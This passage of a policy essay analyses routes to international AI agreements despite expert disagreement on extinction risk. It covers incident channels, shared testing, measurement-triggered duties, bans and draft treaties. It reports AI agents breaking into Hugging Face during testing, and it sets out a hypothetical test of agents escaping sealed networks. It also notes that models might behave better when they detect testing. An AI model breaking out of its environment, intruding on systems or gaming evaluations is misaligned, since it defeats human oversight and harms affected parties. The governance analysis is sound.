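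| Will institutions adapt before AI spreads widely? | Timing | Adoption figures for hospitals, banks and power grids |
| How small a chance of extinction justifies slowing down? | Remedy | Little, since it depends on how people weigh lost benefits against the risk |

Estimates of timing are as sensitive to wording as estimates of extinction. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2024 round that date was 2042, but respondents gave 2098 when asked when machines could automate every occupation. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for the arrival of general AI, assuming it arrives this century.

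Some of the dispute over extinction may be about timing. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics discussed each other's arguments for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was still about 0.1 per cent. Over the next thousand years, however, the two groups gave about 40 and 30 per cent to disastrous outcomes, which the researchers defined more broadly than extinction. The sample is tiny and the horizon very long, but the result suggests that sceptics may accept much of the danger but think it is less urgent. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be before control failed, and similar uncertainty about a threshold made cooperation break down in the climate experiments.

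### Whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community

Members of an epistemic community share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy enterprise. AI researchers as a whole clearly do not, since a third want faster AI development and a third want slower. Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control, come closer.

The experts cited here share values, since they want to prevent a catastrophe, and they broadly agree that training could cause one by producing goals that designers did not intend. Their estimates of the probability differ widely. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, according to SMARTmania's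 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Because these estimates differ so much, agreement on the mechanism gives governments little guidance on how drastic their measures should be.

Their tests of validity are the weakest of the four. Researchers share some methods, such as giving agents chances to cheat on tasks, but have no accepted way of turning the results into a probability. Tucker and colleagues dispute whether an agent's written reasoning counts as evidence. As for a policy enterprise, safety researchers work on the same problems but recommend different things. Nanda stays at DeepMind because he believes his work lowers the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs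 real government oversight, and Irving says that companies could stop on their own. They resemble the American arms controllers whom Adler studied, who worked for a common aim while disagreeing about the causes of conflict.

Many AI safety researchers work for the companies they might want to restrain, a situation Haas did not have to consider. Robert Kehoe, whom the lead industry paid, found its product safe, whereas many AI safety researchers say their employers' product could kill everyone. Their claim is more credible because it goes against their own interests. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. But a warning about a product's power may also advertise it, and Tucker and colleagues accuse the companies of profiting from the alarm.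 Mary Phuong of DeepMind told her interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

The interviews cannot show how typical such views are, because Palisade found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews by the time of SMARTmania's report.

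Where experts work affects their access to evidence more than their sincerity. Reuters reports that safety tools often depend on the limited test data companies choose to disclose, and METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI let them. Employment would also complicate Haas's withdrawal test. If capable agents followed their instructions for years in well-run tests, safety researchers ought to lower their risk estimates or leave the policy debate, but their jobs and reputations would give them reasons to stay.

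Some experts on AI risk have moved into government. Irving, for example, joined Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. Haas calls this step institutionalisation. He compared Mediterranean governments that had experts in office with those that did not, and researchers could do the same for AI.

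## Routes to international AI agreements without expert consensus

Safety researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so they cannot say how drastic governments' measures should be. Governments can still agree on narrower matters, such as warning each other of accidents or testing models in the same way, which require experts to agree on smaller questions. By December 2026 several governments had started on such agreements, but few had accepted legal duties.

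| Step | Legal force | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | The United States signed but has not ratified; China has not signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | None | 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch, but not the United States or China |
| UN Security Council briefing, 23 September | None | Both countries are permanent members |
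| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | Political agreement | Both |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary | President Trump and six American companies |
| Paris Call for AI Security, November | Political pledges | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders |
| US–China understanding on military AI, 19 November | Unwritten | Both, by the American account |
| Bridgetown call for a global framework, 23 November | None | The UN and Barbados issued it; neither power is known to have made a commitment |

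### Notice of incidents

A government that hears early about an AI accident can protect itself whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction. A treaty on reporting accidents requires experts to agree only on what counts as an incident. The nearest precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded. Scientists still dispute how many people that accident killed. The convention requires states to give notice when a release of radioactivity could be significant for another state's safety, but it sets no numerical threshold.

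The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that they did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be on each end of the channel.

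The November talks did not visibly answer these questions. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were due to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for emergencies in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that week promising talks on reducing the risks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

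A channel fails if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. A government may also disbelieve a truthful notice. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, and the traces on the company's network might look the same whether or not someone had. Radioactivity is easier to check. Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl cloud before the Soviet government admitted the accident, whereas a neighbouring country may not notice an AI incident until it has done damage.

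### Shared tests and vocabulary

Laboratories that measure in the same way can compare results even if their directors disagree about what the results mean. The Mediterranean research programme spent its first years working on common methods, and Europe's shared measurements of sulphur gave governments data to negotiate over. For AI, experts would have to agree on how to set up a test, how often to run it and what counts as a failure, but not on what a failure implies for a far more capable model.

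Governments have begun to cooperate on testing AI. In November 2024 the United States and nine other members founded a network of national AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests. China was not a founder. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. On 22 November the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the value of testing AI in each country's own languages. Models perform worse in many of these languages and can be less safe. AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them already have the foundations needed to catch up.

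Washington and Beijing have made less progress on a shared vocabulary and do not yet use the same name for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions of the September agreement, which match closely except that the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text to AI. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same systems, but most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond present AI, so by their definition a treaty limiting it would not cover any existing system.

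Sharing tests for dangerous AI abilities can be dangerous, because a test of whether a model can help make a virus has to include the difficult steps, and a test of hacking skill may reveal which weaknesses the testers know about. The two powers are therefore more likely to share methods than test questions. Shared methods can also be wrong, as the Geneva experts' method for detecting underground nuclear tests was.

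### Duties triggered by measurements

Governments could agree in advance on what a developer must do if a measurement passes a certain level, as they do with harvest rules in fisheries.

Some AI rules already depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. Computing power is easy to calculate from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. No international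 agreement uses such a threshold yet.

A trigger based on behaviour would be closer to what experts worry about. Suppose a treaty's members want to know how often an AI agent, given an ordinary task in a sealed computer network, breaks out of the network. They set the threshold at one run in a hundred. Two public institutes, one from the developer's country and one from another member, write the tasks, keep them secret and run the model 299 times on machines they control.

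If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, the chance that the model never breaks out is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent, so a result of zero is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. The chance of seven or more breakouts at that rate is only about 3 per cent, so that result would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. A result of one to six breakouts would not settle whether the true rate is above or below 1 per cent.

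| Breakouts in 299 runs | Likely true rate | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1 per cent | The developer may release the model |
| 1 to 6 | Could be either | The model stays inside the company while the institutes run more tests |
| 7 or more, or the developer refuses the test | Treated as above 1 per cent | The developer cuts the model off from outside networks and its government notifies the other members within three days; a new test requires a changed model |

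The middle row of the table sets the burden of proof, a question that delayed rules on lead and asbestos. Under the rule in the table, a model that breaks out in 1 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance of immediate release. If the treaty instead allowed release unless the institutes found seven breakouts, the chance would be about 97 per cent. But under the stricter rule, a safer model that breaks out in 0.1 per cent of runs would also be denied immediate release about a quarter of the time.

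If a developer could repeat the test at will, even a model at the threshold would have a better than even chance of at least one clean result within 14 attempts.

Engineers with opposite views on extinction risk could agree on all this arithmetic, but they could not derive the 1 per cent figure from it, because nobody knows which rate in a test corresponds to a dangerous rate outside the test. Governments would have to choose the figure, as they chose which ecosystems to protect when they mapped critical loads for acid rain. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The duty would then fail unnoticed, because the institutes would keep recording clean results.

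### Narrow prohibitions

The superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 partly because they did not need them. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind soldiers before any army was known to have used them in battle, and the United States and China later joined the ban. For bans like these, experts have to agree only that the forbidden act is dangerous and that a definition can separate it from permitted acts.

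For AI, the obvious candidate is a machine's decision to kill or to start a war. In November 2024, Biden and Xi both said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting two years later, Bessent described a much broader understanding that no major military operation would start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

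The 2026 understanding is weaker in form than the one from 2024. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying only that AI must always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance or decided which operations are "major".

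Monitoring is the main weakness. Aircraft could collect debris from a nuclear test, but outsiders cannot see whether an officer made a decision personally or took two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on such recommendations unless rules specify which decisions people must make.

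Governments have moved slowly on broader prohibitions. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit governments extended them only to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and scientists urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A few weeks before that deadline, governments had no such agreement.

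### A framework convention with later protocols

Governments adopted framework conventions on acid rain and ozone while experts still disagreed about the damage. This route requires the least expert consensus, since experts need to agree only that a problem deserves joint study.

The one binding treaty on AI is a framework convention, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature in September 2024. Parties promise that their use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. It does not apply to national defence, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and sets no limits on what AI systems may be able to do. Parties could add protocols, but at present the convention does little to address loss of control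 over AI.

More ambitious proposals came in autumn 2026. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published their call for control of the most advanced models. The Finnish text, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, and IPS Journal later reported more than 20 countries besides Finland and Norway. The leaders want companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

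The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Britain, France, the United States and China were absent from the launch. Stubb would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it belongs to the UN, while Støre looks to the G7 and G20 (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). The signatories did not ask companies to slow their research.

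Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. Apart from the members' own representatives, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, according to IPS Journal. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objected that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand".

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with more than 250 participants. At its close, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year. He wanted national rules that fit together rather than one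 regulatory model for every country.

Berliner Zeitung stresses that the summit's final statement is a political appeal without firm promises of money. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion to start a fund for poorer countries, but the statement names no donors. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, disagree about where rules should come from. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI while it keeps talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A convention could form without the United States, as the Cartagena Protocol did, but most of the companies it would have to affect are American. It could also stop at its first stage, without binding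 limits. The climate convention did gain a protocol with binding limits, but those limits later lapsed.

### Rules as a condition of market access

A small group of countries can set rules without everyone's consent if outsiders want to sell to its members. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions in this way. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These seem to be the commitments of the Paris Call for AI Security. According to allAfrica, President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a market. The signatories have not adopted that condition.

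Experts would have to agree on a test that customs officers, regulators or buyers could rely on, but they would not have to convince governments outside the group. IPS Journal cites earlier bodies that a limited number of countries set up quickly, such as the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. It also recommends consensus minus one, the voting rule that governments use for reviews under the convention on foreign bribery, so that a country cannot veto the report on itself. This rule would not have prevented the deadlock over asbestos exports, because more than one country blocked agreement.

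When a group of countries regulates AI together, companies may refuse to sell there. The group's members then lose the product, while the developer keeps working on it. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union because it considered the rules there unpredictable. Powerful governments may also retaliate or leave. According to IPS Journal, the global minimum tax on companies that the OECD negotiated in 2021 unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States.

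A rule about sales also applies too late to cover a model's testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a ban on selling unsafe models would not have prevented the break-in. To cover such cases, members would have to demand evidence about a company's internal tests, which is asking for much more than a certificate for the finished product.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is between one government and companies from its own country, and nobody can enforce it in court.

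### Draft treaties to halt advanced development

Some campaigners consider all these routes too slow and have drafted their own agreements. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need monitoring. Owners of advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them at registered sites.

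An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need about two years to reach the banned level and a week to reach the monitored one. Small clusters could therefore do little harm under the draft's assumptions. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated for the decade to 2023, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations will produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier.

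In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years, license large training runs and prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment.

Both plans assume researchers agree that present methods could produce AI nobody can control and that governments could prevent this by limiting computing power and research. Researchers agree on neither point. In the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, as many respondents wanted faster AI development as wanted slower. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist.

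A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Governments could adopt such a ban without expert consensus but would need that consensus to lift it. As with the whaling moratorium, members that opposed the activity for other reasons could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

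### Arguments for and against agreeing now

Two rivals can gain from a joint rule even if they disagree about the odds of disaster. Suppose two equally advanced countries compete for a lead in AI worth 1,000 to the winner. A country that skips safety tests raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, but adds a 5 per cent chance of an accident in which each country loses 1,000.

| What the countries do | Country A expects | Country B expects |
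|---|---|---|
| Both test | 500 | 500 |
| A skips, B tests | 600 − 50 = 550 | 400 − 50 = 350 |
| Both skip | 500 − 100 = 400 | 500 − 100 = 400 |

Each country does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip and end up with 400 instead of 500. If the added chance of an accident were 1 per cent, they would still do better if both tested, with 500 instead of 480. If it were above 10 per cent, each would test regardless of what the other did. A sceptic and a pessimist can therefore support the same rule, if each can see whether the other side is testing. The example leaves out the cost of the tests and any third country that ignores the rule.

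Uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse in the climate experiments, which counts against this optimism. A second obstacle is that AI is valuable to its makers, as tobacco was. According to The Brussels Times, the industry is split, with executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta have wanted to press ahead.

The third is rivalry, which was strong in November. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. When Trump announced the joint guardrails at a press conference, he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump has more room to talk because the United States is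 confident it is ahead, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Each of these obstacles was enough to stall an earlier regime, and all three apply to AI. They matter less for some routes than for others. A warning after an accident causes the sender some embarrassment and does not depend on any threshold, whereas a halt to advanced training would take away what the companies and both governments value most.

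Others think governments should not want early rules at all. Kratsios objects that regulators would be guessing. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations gives him some support, since Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, and two years earlier GPT-4 had been almost the only one. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on who may build AI would leave society more fragile if the limits failed. They prefer to build resilience through measures such as stronger computer security and incident reporting.

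These measures overlap with the first route, so disagreement about early rules need not delay a system of warnings. The argument for resilience is weaker for an irreversible loss of control, because there would be no later chance to learn from it. A rule with a fixed review date does less harm if it turns out to be mistaken.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants protection that small states could use themselves. When she was asked at Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign AI models, she said that being able to stop using a product had to be a condition of buying it. A buyer could write that condition into a contract without a treaty, but this would not stop an agent running on servers in another country.
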